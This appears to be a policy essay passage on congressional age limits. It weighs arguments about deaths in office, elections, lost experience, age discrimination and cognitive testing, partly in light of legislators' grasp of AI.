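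Supporters of age limits also point to members who die or fall ill in office. Craig (2026), in *Age Limits for Federal Office Are Wildly Popular*, counts nine members of Congress who died between January 2023 and April 2026, seven of them aged 70 or over. In 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by one vote, shortly after the death of Gerry Connolly, a 75-year-old Democrat. Mitch McConnell, 84, missed three months of Senate business in 2026 after a fall. An empty seat could also decide a close vote on AI. This is the supporters' strongest argument, but it is about illness rather than a failure to understand technology.

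Supporters add that elections are a weak check because incumbents rarely face serious challengers. Opponents reply that voters who want a younger representative can elect one, as several districts did in 2026, and that an age limit would stop other voters from keeping an older one.

Opponents also worry about lost experience. A limit of 75 would remove members engaged with AI, such as Don Beyer and Chuck Grassley, along with members who have never used a chatbot. Research on term limits suggests that a legislature can lose influence to the executive when experienced members leave. An age limit should do less damage, since a member who takes office at 40 could still serve for decades.

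One objection to age limits is that they discriminate, because people of the same age differ greatly in health and ability. American law allows such limits in some jobs. States may require civil servants to retire at a certain age, and in 1991 the Supreme Court let Missouri require its judges to retire at 70. But voters choose legislators, so an age limit for them restricts voters as well as candidates.

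Tests of health and mental capacity would meet part of this objection, and Change Research found broad support for them. They would remove a 66-year-old member who could no longer do the job without excluding a capable 86-year-old. They would not measure whether members understood AI. Requiring members of Congress to pass them would probably also take a constitutional amendment. Until then, a chamber can remove a sitting member only by a two-thirds vote to expel.
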